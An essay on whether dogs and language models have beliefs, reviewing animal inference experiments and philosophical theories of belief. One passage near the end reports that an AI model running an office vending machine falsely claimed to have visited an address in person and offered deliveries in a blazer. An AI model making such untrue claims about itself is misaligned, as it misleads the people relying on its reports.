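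Fellows, who agrees with Frey that animals have no beliefs, says in the 2000 article that nothing moral follows from this. If pain matters in itself, he is right about the most important case, since it would be just as wrong to torment a dog that believed nothing. But his claim is probably too strong, because some harms depend on belief. If an owner abandons her dog and it waits for weeks at the door, part of what seems bad is that the dog expects her to come back.

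## What experiments show about belief and inference in dogs and other animals

A dog that still waits at the door weeks after its owner left may expect her to come back, or it may just be in the habit of going there at six because for years this led to a greeting. Its behaviour looks the same in either case. Psychologists distinguish expectation from habit by changing how much an animal wants the result of an action and seeing whether its behaviour changes immediately.

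### A spoiled reward

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment of this kind, known as outcome devaluation, in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and occasionally gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever, let some rats eat the food they had worked for and others the free food, and injected both groups with lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats sick. Later they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the rats that had come to dislike the free food.

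This is hard to explain if pressing was only a habit. On the traditional account, a habit is a link between a situation and a response, and rewards strengthen it. The link contains no information about what the reward was, so a rat acting from habit should press as usual until it tastes the nasty pellet again. The rats got no pellets during the test, so they could not have learned from tasting one and must have kept some record of which food the lever brought.

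That record works much like a belief. It guided the rats in combination with what they now wanted, and it could be false, as it was during the test, when pressing no longer produced pellets but rats that still liked them kept pressing.

In 1996, Dickinson and other colleagues trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After one of the foods lost its appeal, the rats pushed less in the direction that had brought it. The sight of the pole should have reminded them of both foods equally, so the difference must have come from what each movement brought. This makes it less likely that the lever in the earlier experiment put the rats off merely by making them think of the food, with no belief involved. Rats also press a lever less once free food starts to arrive just as often without a press, even though food still follows a press as often as before,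 so they seem sensitive to whether pressing makes a difference. An elaborate enough theory of association might explain this too, and psychologists still disagree about it.

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's behaviour by beliefs and desires only if it passes tests like these. Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails them. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from a chick whenever it walked towards the bowl and came closer whenever it walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. They evidently wanted the food, but their running did not depend on any belief about what it would achieve.

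Practice can also turn an action into a habit. Adams found in 1982 that rats which had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after he spoiled the food, whereas rats which had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. So a dog that has met its owner at the door every evening for ten years may now go there out of habit rather than because of a belief, even if a belief once led it there. A comparable test would be to make the owner's company unpleasant for the dog somewhere else, then see whether it still went to the door.

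The experiment is also relevant to reasoning, because no rat had ever pressed the lever and then been sick. A rat that stopped pressing had combined two things it learned separately: that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad. Wright, who thinks that a smart dog can act for reasons, could call this simple practical reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would want to know whether the rat was following a logical rule, and the experiment doesn't show whether it was. But the evidence that the rat has a belief is how that belief combines with something else the rat has learned, so the experiment is not a clear example of belief without reasoning.

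### Objects out of sight

To believe that its owner is coming, a dog must be able to represent someone who isn't there. Dogs can keep track of things they have seen disappear. Fiset, Beaulieu and Landry reported in 2003 that dogs that had watched a toy disappear behind one of several boxes could still find it after waiting behind a screen for up to four minutes. Their accuracy fell as the wait grew longer but stayed above chance.

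Dogs do less well when they have to work out where something has gone. In one task, the experimenter puts a toy in a small container, carries the container behind one of several boxes, secretly leaves the toy there, and then shows that the container is empty. *Dog-logic* (Erdőhegyi, Topál and colleagues, 2007) reviews the disagreement about whether dogs can solve this task. Gagnon and Doré reported in the early 1990s that dogs could. Collier-Baker and colleagues repeated the task in 2004 with further controls and found that dogs tended to search whichever box the container ended up next to.

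In 2001, John Watson and colleagues ran an experiment close to the story of Chrysippus' dog. Dogs and young children searched for an object that might be behind any of three screens. After finding nothing behind two of them, a searcher who concludes that the object must be behind the third should speed up, while one who is merely losing heart should slow down. The children tended to speed up and the dogs slowed down. The dogs may have slowed for some reason other than losing heart, but one would not expect a dog to slow down if it had just worked out where the object was.

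Brain recordings give better evidence that dogs can represent absent things. Marianna Boros and colleagues (2024) placed electrodes on the heads of 18 pet dogs. Each dog heard its owner name a toy it knew and then saw the owner hold up either that toy or a different one. The brain's electrical response differed between the right toy and the wrong one, and the difference was larger for words that owners thought their dogs knew well. Hearing the name must have made the dogs recall something about the toy before they saw one, since otherwise the wrong toy would not have conflicted with anything.

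An animal or person can call something to mind without believing anything about it. The dogs' brain response resembles the N400, a human response that is larger when a word does not fit what came before. After people hear "salt", the N400 is smaller for "pepper" than for an unrelated word, but hearing "salt" does not make them believe there is pepper nearby. So the brain recordings show that a dog can have an absent toy in mind. The searches for hidden toys come closer to showing belief, because the dog acts as if the toy were in a particular place.

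Some dogs may use words to rule things out. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) describes Rico, a border collie who knew the names of more than 200 objects. When his owner asked for a toy by a name he had never heard, Rico went to the next room and brought back the only unfamiliar object there. He may have concluded that the new name could not belong to any toy whose name he knew. A simpler explanation is that he found the new toy more interesting, but this would not explain why he normally brought familiar toys when his owner named them.

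### A toy under one of two pots

Erdőhegyi and colleagues tested inference more directly with a cups task, in which an animal must use partial information to find a reward under one of several covers. Thirty-five pet dogs each faced two upturned flowerpots, and an experimenter hid a ball under one of them behind a barrier. Each flowerpot had a second pot inside it, so the experimenter could lift both to show what was underneath, or lift only the outer one and reveal nothing. She looked back and forth between the dog and whichever pot she was handling. Every dog had two trials in each of six conditions.

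The team then repeated the experiment with 30 other dogs, using strings that ran into the next room, so that the dogs saw the pots move without anyone touching them. The share of correct choices was as follows:

| What the dog saw before choosing | Pots lifted by hand | Pots lifted by strings |
|---|---|---|
| What was under both pots | 99% | 95% |
| The ball under one pot; the other pot did not move | 99% | 98% |
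| The ball under one pot; only the outer layer of the other lifted | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing under one pot; only the outer layer of the other lifted | 73% | 67% |
| Nothing under one pot; the other pot did not move | 26% | 28% |
| Only the outer layers lifted | about 50% | about 50% |

The evidence for inference comes from trials in which the experimenter handled both pots equally but showed only that one of them was empty. The dogs chose correctly in 73 per cent of these trials (51 of 70). Each of the 35 dogs had two trials, and 16 chose correctly both times while 19 did so once. If all the dogs had guessed, about nine would have been wrong both times, but none was. The dogs do not seem to have found the ball by smell, because they did no better than chance when the experimenter lifted only the outer layers.

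When she handled only the empty pot, the dogs chose correctly 18 times out of 70, so about three times in four they went to a pot they had seen was empty. The dogs in the string experiment did much the same, so movement was enough to attract them. In a third experiment, 25 dogs that didn't know where the ball was had to choose between a box that a person had touched and a box that had moved by itself. Fourteen chose the touched box both times, and five chose the moving box both times. Erdőhegyi and colleagues conclude that dogs can infer by exclusion, but that their attraction to movement and to what people do often hides this ability.

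The evidence for that is thin, though it may be right. A dog that guesses has a one in four chance of being right both times, so two trials are too few to show which dogs made the inference. The warm-up may also have helped the dogs choose correctly. In two of the warm-up trials, each dog watched the experimenter hide the ball and then lift only the outer layer of that pot, and it got to play with the ball if it chose correctly. In the trials that produced the 73 per cent, the correct pot was again the one where only the outer layer had moved. Two warm-up trials are not much training, but they may be enough to explain an effect that isn't very large.

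In *Inference in wolves and dogs*, Rivas-Blanco, Krause and colleagues (2025) used sound instead of sight. They gave 11 dogs and 10 wolves a choice between an empty cup and a cup of meat and dry food that rattled when shaken. When the experimenter shook only the full cup, the dogs chose it 73 per cent of the time. When the experimenter shook only the empty cup, the dogs chose the full one 27 per cent of the time, which means they went to the shaken cup equally often whether or not it rattled.

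When the experimenter shook both cups in turn, the dogs were right 53 per cent of the time and tended to choose whichever cup had moved last. The wolves also tended to choose the last cup moved, though they were less drawn than the dogs to a single shaken cup. Lampe and colleagues had found in 2017 that wolves, but not dogs, could solve this task. But their experimenter always shook the full cup first, so the wolves could have succeeded by choosing the first cup that made a noise.

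The study does not show that dogs can't infer. An animal can work out that a silent cup is empty only if it knows that food rattles in such a cup, and these animals never saw inside the cups. A dog might be able to infer from one cup being empty that the food is in the other, but fail because it never learned that the silent cup was empty. Rivas-Blanco and colleagues leave open whether the animals lacked the ability or the set-up distracted them.

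Dogs choosing between photographs on a screen can't be swayed by moving pots or helpful people. Aust, Range and colleagues (2008), in *Inferential reasoning by exclusion in pigeons, dogs, and humans*, taught six dogs that choosing any of four photographs would bring a reward and choosing any of four others would not. The dogs then saw one of the unrewarded photographs next to a new one, and three of the six preferred the new one. Those three might have liked novelty or been avoiding the unrewarded photograph. To test this, the experimenters paired the photograph these dogs had chosen with another new one. A dog that liked novelty should switch to the newer photograph, while a dog that had only been avoiding unrewarded ones should have no preference. All three dogs stayed with their earlier choice, as if they had concluded that it would bring a reward. Of six pigeons, only one reached this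 last stage, and it switched to the newer photograph.

This is probably the best evidence that dogs can infer by exclusion, but it comes from three dogs, and they may have come to prefer a picture just because they had already chosen it.

### Why two cups are not enough

Even if dogs always chose correctly between two pots, this would not show that they use the disjunctive syllogism "A or B; not A; therefore B". A dog that just avoids empty pots would also choose correctly. *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* describes a less obvious possibility, that an animal might treat each pot as a place where the food may be, without seeing any connection between them. When it learns that A is empty, it tries B, but it is no more confident than before that the food is in B.

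Extra cups help identify an animal that merely avoids the empty cup, because they give it other cups to choose from. In the three-cup task, the experimenter hides one piece of food under a single cup and another under one of a pair. Only the single cup is sure to have food. The four-cup task, which Mody and Carey developed for children in 2016, has two pairs of cups, with one piece of food in each pair. The experimenter shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must then have food, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. An animal that merely avoids the empty cup will choose equally among the remaining three.

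In a variation on the four-cup task, the experimenter lifts a cup that does have food under it and takes the food away. The cup paired with it must be empty, so the animal should go to the other pair. This variation also helps to exclude animals that simply go to the cup next to the one just lifted.

Leahy and Carey have suggested another way an animal could pass the two-cup task without the syllogism. It might guess which cup has the food and treat its guess as a fact, replacing it only if it turns out to be wrong. In the four-cup task, it would then "know" of one good cup in each pair and choose between them at random.

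Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, gave all these tasks to chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Sixteen took the two-cup task, and those that passed went on to the other tasks. The table compares their scores with the scores each method would produce. The last column gives the share of choices that went to the other pair, which would be 67 per cent by chance.

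| | Two cups | Three cups | Four cups, one shown empty | Four cups, food removed from one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids empty cups, otherwise chooses at random | 100% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Makes one guess about each pair | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Works out which cups must have food | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chimpanzees | 95% | 51% | 48% | 85% |

The chimpanzees' scores are closest to those of an animal that makes one guess about each pair. They did take some account of the pairs, since they chose the corresponding cup 48 per cent of the time when the cups formed pairs, but only 29 per cent of the time when the experimenter hid two pieces of food among four unpaired cups. Poor memory does not seem to fully explain their low scores, because they did no better in a simpler version in which the empty cup stayed open in front of them.

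Engelmann and colleagues also consider Rescorla's explanation of Chrysippus' dog, in which the animal adjusts probabilities as it learns more. This would explain why the chimpanzees were more likely to choose a cup after finding its partner empty. It would not so easily explain why they chose a guaranteed reward only about half the time, since an animal that tracked the probabilities should have preferred it to an even chance.

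### Other apes, baboons and parrots

Chimpanzees seem to understand that what is in one cup can depend on what is in another. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let a chimpanzee choose between two cups before giving it any information. The experimenter then opened the other cup and took it away with whatever was inside. The chimpanzee could now keep its own unopened cup or exchange it for a piece of food half the size of the hidden one. Chimpanzees took the small piece more often when the opened cup had held the food. Avoiding cups they had seen were empty can't explain this, because they had not seen inside their own. They seem to have treated the food in the other cup as a sign that theirs was empty.

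In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025), Jones and Call tested 19 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans with two pairs of cups. When the experimenter opened the first cup, the apes went to the other pair nearly as often if it was empty (60 per cent of the time) as if it had food (69 per cent). One orangutan did far better in a version in which she opened the first cup herself. She went to the other pair 89 per cent of the time after finding food and 8 per cent after finding nothing.

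The orangutan might have worked out where the remaining food was, or she might have followed the rule "move after a win, stay after a loss". To check, Jones and Call sometimes hid both pieces of food under the same pair, so that an animal that found one piece should stay with that pair. The orangutan sometimes moved to the other pair anyway. The two ways of hiding the food may have confused her, but these mistakes make her earlier success weaker evidence that she was reasoning.

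Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon (2021), in *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys*, concluded that monkeys can work through an entire disjunctive syllogism. They let baboons open the first cup themselves. Only four of nine baboons passed the preliminary tests, and three of those four reliably tried the other cup in a pair after finding the first one empty.

After finding food, however, the same three baboons moved to the other pair no more often than chance would predict. This does not strictly contradict the claim, because "A or B" can be true when both A and B are. A baboon that understood "or" this way could conclude B from "not A" and still learn nothing about B from finding food under A. A simpler explanation is that the baboons tended to search nearby. Jones and Call point out that an animal that opened a cup at random and then always tried one next to it would stay within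 the pair three times in four. Because it would do this whether or not the first cup held food, it would seem to reason well after finding nothing and badly after finding food.

The best results so far come from grey parrots. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that a parrot called Griffin passed the three-cup and four-cup tasks and did better than five-year-old children. Controls showed that he had not simply learned to choose the cup next to the empty one. But Griffin had years of training in using English words, so he is a poor example of an animal without language. Pepperberg and Hartsfield therefore gave the four-cup task to three other grey parrots. They report in *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* (2025) that the ability is not limited to one bird with long experience of experiments.

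If other laboratories confirm this, Davidson was wrong about at least some animals that cannot hold a conversation. We would still learn little about dogs, because parrots and dogs are only distantly related. Rivas-Blanco and colleagues doubt that tasks with three or four cups would suit dogs, since they are easily distracted even with two.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Chimpanzees did not do especially well at logic, but they seem to be good at weighing evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave them evidence that a reward was in one place, then conflicting evidence that it was in another. The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the later evidence was weaker and switched when it was stronger, as a mathematical model of rational belief revision predicted. Neither always following the latest clue nor always keeping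 the first choice would produce this pattern.

This comes close to what Flores requires of a belief. A sceptic might still suggest that a chimpanzee goes to whatever attracts it most, and that seeing food attracts it more than hearing something rattle. Its choices would then look as though it had weighed the evidence, even if it had not.

The researchers therefore also tested what chimpanzees do when something undermines the first piece of evidence. For example, a rattling box is no longer much evidence of food once they learn there is a stone inside. The sound is the same, so an animal that was merely attracted to each clue would have no reason to change its choice. The chimpanzees took such information into account. This is better evidence of belief than the effect of a stronger clue, because they responded to what a clue now indicated about the food.

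Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent evidence and evaluate it in a reflective process. This is harder to establish, because a chimpanzee that learns about the stone might have a thought about stones and food, such as "there's a stone in there, so perhaps there's no food", without also thinking "my reason for choosing this box was a bad one". Davidson's argument about surprise raised the same difficulty.

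*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022) describes some further evidence for reflection. When new evidence conflicted with equally strong earlier evidence, apes looked for more information, and they first checked the place where they had originally believed the reward to be. An ape that was comparing its reasons would be expected to do this, but an ape that merely felt uncertain might also have looked again and started with the place it had thought of first.

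Even if the chimpanzees were not reflecting, they were revising what they took to be true in light of evidence. McHugh and Way could count that as inference, because they do not require a reasoner to think about whether the evidence supports the new belief. Boghossian could count it only if the chimpanzees took the evidence to support their new choice, and the experiments support that part of the conclusion least well.

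### What the dogs' mistakes mean

A dog can avoid a pot it has just seen to be empty by remembering what it saw, without inferring anything. So an inability to infer can't by itself explain the 26 per cent in the flowerpot experiment. The dogs may have forgotten what they saw, or they may have taken the experimenter's handling of the pot as a request to go there, whatever they believed about the ball.

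One result makes the mistake somewhat stronger evidence against inference. In their third experiment, Erdőhegyi and colleagues showed dogs where the ball was and then touched or moved the other box, and the dogs still went to the ball. If the dogs in the earlier experiments had inferred where the ball was, one might expect them to have gone to it just as reliably. They may not have inferred it, but a dog may also be less sure of something it has inferred than of something it has seen, and so more easily led away from it.

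Failing a test is good evidence that an animal lacks an ability only if an animal with the ability would probably have passed. Most people fail Wason's card task, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason with "if". Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, and going where a person points or reaches usually benefits them. A dog that could infer might well ignore its inference and go where a person seemed to be directing it. The low scores are therefore about what one would expect whether or not dogs can infer by exclusion.

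The case that dogs have beliefs depends much less on these scores. Dogs remember where a toy went, search for it after several minutes, and ignore distractions when they know where it is. They have not been tested as strictly as the rats with the spoiled food, but it would be surprising if rats acted on beliefs about what a lever brings and dogs never acted on beliefs about where a toy is. The case that dogs infer depends on a modest average over many dogs given two trials each, three dogs tested with photographs, and a collie that may have liked new toys. So there is more reason to think the dog at the door believes its owner is coming than that it worked this out, though there is no good reason yet to think it couldn't.

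## What each theory of belief says of a dog and of a language model

The experiments show how dogs behave with hidden toys and covered food. Whether this behaviour involves belief also depends on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some explain belief by behaviour, others by what goes on inside the believer or by the practice of giving reasons. Most of them had people in mind, who both act and talk, so a theory can easily count dogs as believers but not language models, or the reverse.

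### Belief as a predictable pattern

According to interpretationism, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict well by ascribing beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Dennett's version through three ways of predicting behaviour. In the "physical stance", we apply the laws of physics, which is enough to predict a diver's path to the water. In the "design stance", we assume that a thing works as it should, for example to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. In the "intentional stance", we ascribe beliefs and desires to something and expect it to act rationally on them. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from physics or design but follows a pattern that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and accurately.

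Suppose a dog runs to the door when it hears its owner's car, stays in its basket when it hears the neighbour's, and tries the back door if its owner doesn't appear at the front. We can predict all of this by assuming that the dog wants to greet its owner and believes she has arrived, and nobody could predict it from the dog's muscles and nerves. So on Dennett's theory the dog has that belief. If another dog goes to the front door at six whatever it hears, we can predict its behaviour just as well by assuming that it always goes at six, so there is no reason to credit it with a belief.

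Dennett's theory also makes Stich's problem less serious. "My owner is here" and "the one who feeds me is here" may predict the dog's behaviour equally well. If they do, Dennett thought there may be no fact about which of them the dog believes.

A chat assistant does well by this standard too. Assuming that it knows the timetable and wants to help is a better way to predict what it will say about trains than tracing the billions of numbers inside it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) treats this predictive success as the most straightforward argument for ascribing mental states to language models. The argument is weaker for a "base model", a network that has learned only to continue text. It may write as a physicist one time and as an astrologer the next, so no single set of beliefs predicts much of what it writes.

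Davidson, also an interpretationist, held that an interpreter must make sense of a creature's words and beliefs together. On his version, a dog has no beliefs, but a language model might.

### Belief as a readiness to act, think and feel

Dispositionalists say that to believe it is raining is to be disposed to act, react and think as if it were. Early versions of this view mentioned only behaviour, which caused two problems. First, a man who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will help. Second, some beliefs hardly show in behaviour, such as that of a Muscovite in 1937 who silently condemned Stalin's purges.

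Eric Schwitzgebel's version therefore adds dispositions to think and feel, such as a tendency to draw conclusions from the belief or to feel surprised if it turns out false. Someone with the full set of dispositions has the belief, and someone with only some of them is an in-between case.

The dog at the door fits much of the profile. It gets up, and it would probably stop waiting if it found its owner upstairs. If dogs are conscious, as most people assume, it may feel something when a stranger comes in instead of its owner. It can't say, aloud or to itself, that its owner is coming, so it lacks the part of the profile that requires words.

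A language model is nearly the opposite case. It says the train leaves at six however the question is worded, works out when the traveller should leave home, and corrects someone who says seven. But it doesn't catch trains itself, and nobody knows whether it feels anything. *AI Wellbeing* points out that on Schwitzgebel's view a system that can't be conscious could be at most a borderline believer. It objects that he gives no argument for including feelings, since dispositions to think would already solve the problems with the purely behavioural version. Declan Smithies takes the opposite view, that believing something just is feeling conviction or being disposed to feel it. If he is right, a model without feelings has no beliefs, however well it answers.

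### Belief as something stored in the head

If an alien settled in the United States and became a tax lawyer and football fan, a dispositionalist or interpretationist could say that he believes tax returns are due in April without knowing what is inside his head. A representationalist would first have to find out whether something inside him represents the April deadline and plays the right causal role.

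For Fodor, the representation is a sentence in a "language of thought", an inner code separate from any spoken language. A woman believes that snails are hermaphrodites if she has an inner sentence with that meaning that she can use as a premise and in deciding what to do. Fodor thought the code must be like a language because thoughts seem to have parts that people can recombine. For example, anyone who can think that Mary loves John can normally also think that John loves Mary.

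A dog that searches for a toy behind the correct box has some inner state that plays roughly this role. The format of that state is much harder to establish. It would help to know whether a dog that can think the cat is chasing the puppy can also think the puppy is chasing the cat. But even if it can, the format would remain uncertain, because the parts of a map-like state can be rearranged in the same way.

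Language models are easier to open up. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take five conditions from theories of representation and argue that models meet them all:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect what the model writes.
- The model reasons with them in roughly the ways that common sense expects.
- The relations among them mirror relations in the world, such as those between colours.
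- They result from a process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. Part of it comes from a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its internal states track the board, and changing those states changes its next move. But Goldstein and Levinstein think a believer must also be disposed to act, and they find the evidence that language models have this disposition suggestive but inconclusive.

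*AI Wellbeing* avoids part of this difficulty by considering language agents. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program keeps a file in English of what each resident observes and wants. A language model picks out the relevant memories and writes a plan for the day, and the resident acts on it. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the others and asked what they would like to do there. The sentences in its file can be true or false, and together with its goals they cause its behaviour. According to *AI Wellbeing*, such agents satisfy Fodor's theory, with English as their language of thought.

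This may be too quick. The sentence "the party is on the 14th" means something to English speakers whether it is in the agent's file or in a note on a fridge. The difference is that the agent uses the sentence and the fridge doesn't. But the agent relies on the language model to read the file, so whether the sentence means anything to the agent seems to depend on whether it means anything to the model.

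### Belief and biological function

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan explain representation by the function of inner states. On Dretske's account, an organism represents that a condition holds if one of its parts is now in a certain state, and the part's function is to enter that state only when the condition holds. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points downwards, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. The magnets therefore represent the direction of safer water.

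Dretske did not think the bacteria have beliefs. He held that a believer needs many such systems working together to guide its behaviour, and must have acquired some of them by associative learning. A dog easily meets both conditions. Dretske regarded the exact boundary between dogs and bacteria as a question of terminology.

A language model has no evolutionary ancestors, so some philosophers deny that it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that training is also a process of selection, since it keeps adjusting the network towards better results. That seems right, but it matters what training selects for. In the main phase, the network learns to predict text, which includes popular falsehoods as well as truths. If many people write that bats are blind, a state that helps predict this tracks what people write about bats, not how bats see. What people write about train times, by contrast,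 is usually accurate. Later training rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, which favours true answers but also pleasing ones. So training may well give a model's states the function of representing something, but it is less clear whether they represent trains or what people say about trains.

### How human a belief has to be

*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract about animals, requires an animal with beliefs to have some representations with language-like structure, and to form, store and update them in ways similar to human belief.

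The abstract cites logical inference in parrots and other animals, and tentative signs of abstract representation in bees, as evidence of language-like structure. It cites two effects seen in several non-human species as evidence of human-like updating. One is effort justification, which resembles the student's fondness for a fraternity with humiliating initiation rites. The other is a tendency to value one of two similar options less after rejecting it. An animal may show some of these features and not others, so *The Lower Bounds of Belief* concludes that a great many species probably have beliefs but the boundary is fuzzy.

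Under the proposal, the three dogs' preference for a photograph they had already chosen might be a small sign that they update their attitudes as people do, even if they inferred nothing.

One objection is that the proposal favours humans, a fault the philosopher Ned Block called "chauvinism". The proposal implies that a creature whose mind worked by quite different laws would have no beliefs, even if everyone who met it thought it did. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* replies that belief is a natural kind, a real category in nature like gold, and that researchers have to start from the examples they know best. Later discoveries may lead them to broaden the category.

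This reply justifies starting with human belief, but it leaves open how broad the category is. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* makes this point with a comparison from biology. Vertebrate and insect eyes use different kinds of light-sensitive cell, which respond to light in electrically opposite ways. The vertebrate kind is essential to vertebrate vision but not to vision in general. Similarly, if the subject is human belief, language models probably don't qualify. A model gets most of its information during training, and it often loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends. It also presumably lacks the discomfort at contrary evidence that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider typical of belief. If the subject is a broader category that includes human belief, whether language models qualify remains an open question.

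### Belief and giving reasons

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), connects belief with what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who claims that a thing is red takes on a commitment, which others can challenge and which the speaker can use to support further claims, such as that the thing is coloured. A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things isn't making a claim, because it can't use the word as a reason for anything. On this view, the dog has no beliefs in the full sense.

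Another argument for a similar conclusion starts from degrees of confidence. A woman who believes she locked her car may leave an umbrella in it without checking, but go back to check before leaving a violin there. How sure she is and what she could lose together explain what she does better than her belief that the car is locked. Perhaps, then, the purpose of belief is to keep track of what someone would offer or accept as a reason, rather than to explain behaviour. People need to keep track of this to coordinate with one another. In that case a dog could be fairly confident that its owner is coming, and act sensibly on that, without believing it.

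The argument shows that explaining action and giving reasons are different roles, but it doesn't settle which role the word "belief" should refer to. A dog that is almost certain its owner is outside still seems to take her to be there.

Language models give reasons whenever someone asks and often withdraw a claim when challenged, so the case that they have beliefs looks strongest under the theories where the case for the dog is weakest. But it is doubtful whether a model can be committed to anything. It loses nothing when it is wrong, and in a new conversation it may repeat a claim it has just withdrawn. Its stated reasons may also have played no part in producing its answer.

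The table gives the most plausible verdict on each theory.

| Theory | What belief requires | The dog | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Dennett) | Behaviour that ascribing beliefs predicts well | Yes, unless a habit explains as much | Yes for a chat assistant; doubtful for a base model |
| Dispositionalism about behaviour | Being disposed to act as if something were so | Yes | In what it writes; more fully if it can also act |
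| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Being disposed to think and feel accordingly too | Largely, if dogs are conscious | Borderline at most, unless it is conscious |
| Representationalism (Fodor) | A language-like inner representation with the right role | Probably the role; the format is unknown | Perhaps; the case is clearer for language agents |
| Biological function (Dretske, Millikan) | Inner states with the function of tracking the world | Yes | Depends on what training selects for |
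| *The Lower Bounds of Belief* | Language-like structure and human-like updating | Possibly | Probably not |
| Giving reasons (Brandom) | Commitments that one can defend | No | Only if it can be committed to what it writes |

### The dispute about language models

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue from what language models do rather than from a theory of belief. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, language models can answer questions and make suggestions, so they have beliefs and desires. Answering a question sincerely normally means saying what one takes to be true, but a departure board can "answer" the question of when the train leaves without believing anything. Cappelen and Dever's argument needs models to answer in the first sense, and their opponents deny that models do.

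Shanahan is one of these opponents. On his view, someone who asks a model when the train leaves finds out which words are likely to follow that question, given the text the model learned from. He thinks it is wrong to say that the model believes the train leaves at six, because the model is a system that continues text.

A common reply draws on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. For how people sense temperature, these are the task (telling whether it is too hot or too cold), the procedure (comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells), and the nerves and brain regions that carry it out. These descriptions are compatible, so "it predicts the next word" can be a complete description of a language model at one level without ruling out "it believes that the train leaves at six" at another. Otherwise,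 an equally complete description of neurons would show that people have no beliefs.

This defeats the claim that a model can't have beliefs because it predicts words, but it doesn't show that the model has any. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* also accepts a related objection about what models say about themselves. People constantly write about their thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on their writing will do the same whether or not it has thoughts or feelings. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and offered to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

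A model's claims about its inner life are poor evidence about that life, because training on text can explain why it makes them. Training on text also explains its answers about trains, but this is a weaker objection to counting those answers as evidence of belief, since people also form beliefs by reading. A traveller may know the timetable only from having read it.

Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that people should treat a chatbot as playing a role. A reader can predict what Hamlet will do from his beliefs and desires without thinking that Hamlet exists. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises two objections to the stronger view that there is nothing behind the role, which it calls "mere roleplay". Companies design some companion apps to make users forget they are dealing with a fiction. More importantly, an actor playing Hamlet has beliefs and intentions of her own, which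 explain why Hamlet's behaviour makes sense. If a model has none, something else must explain why the character it plays behaves coherently.

A defender could point to a Surrealist game in which each person adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can look like a coherent figure that nobody intended. The comparison fits base models quite well, but it is less convincing for an assistant that keeps up one character while it searches the web, takes in new information and works with other systems.

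*Three frameworks for AI mentality* leans more towards a middle position, that models are "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. It distinguishes "deep" concepts, such as nausea, which depend on particular bodily mechanisms, from "shallow" ones, which apply to anything that behaves and functions in the right way. Belief seems fairly shallow. If explorers found a city built by aliens with no emotions or sensations like ours, they could hardly make sense of it without supposing that the aliens had beliefs and desires.

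The paper also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in inference, and how much feeling goes with it. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas a language model's cover almost any subject and can combine to produce new conclusions. A language model would then be more of a believer than a chess computer, though still unlike a person. This view fits the mixed verdicts in the table better than a plain yes or no. But it doesn't completely answer Shanahan, who could accept every such measurement and still say that "belief" is a misleading name for what is measured.

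### Who the believer would be

If a chatbot believes that the train leaves at six, it isn't obvious what has the belief. It could be the trained network, which may be serving thousands of people at once. It could also be the system as it runs in one conversation, or the character the network is playing.

Suppose a traveller tells a chatbot that the six o'clock train has been cancelled, and it advises her to take the bus. In another conversation, the same network still tells someone else to catch the train. If the network is the believer, it seems to believe both that the train is running and that it isn't. If each conversation has its own believer, there is no contradiction, but many of that believer's beliefs last only as long as the conversation. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that what a model picks up from users usually belongs to one conversation or, if the system has a memory,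 to one user's account.

The network can also play someone who believes that the earth is flat, and it will then defend this view as fluently as it defended the opposite a minute earlier. It would be odd to say that the network has changed its mind. The flat-earther doesn't have the belief either if he is a fictional character, as he seems to be, because fictional characters don't literally believe anything.

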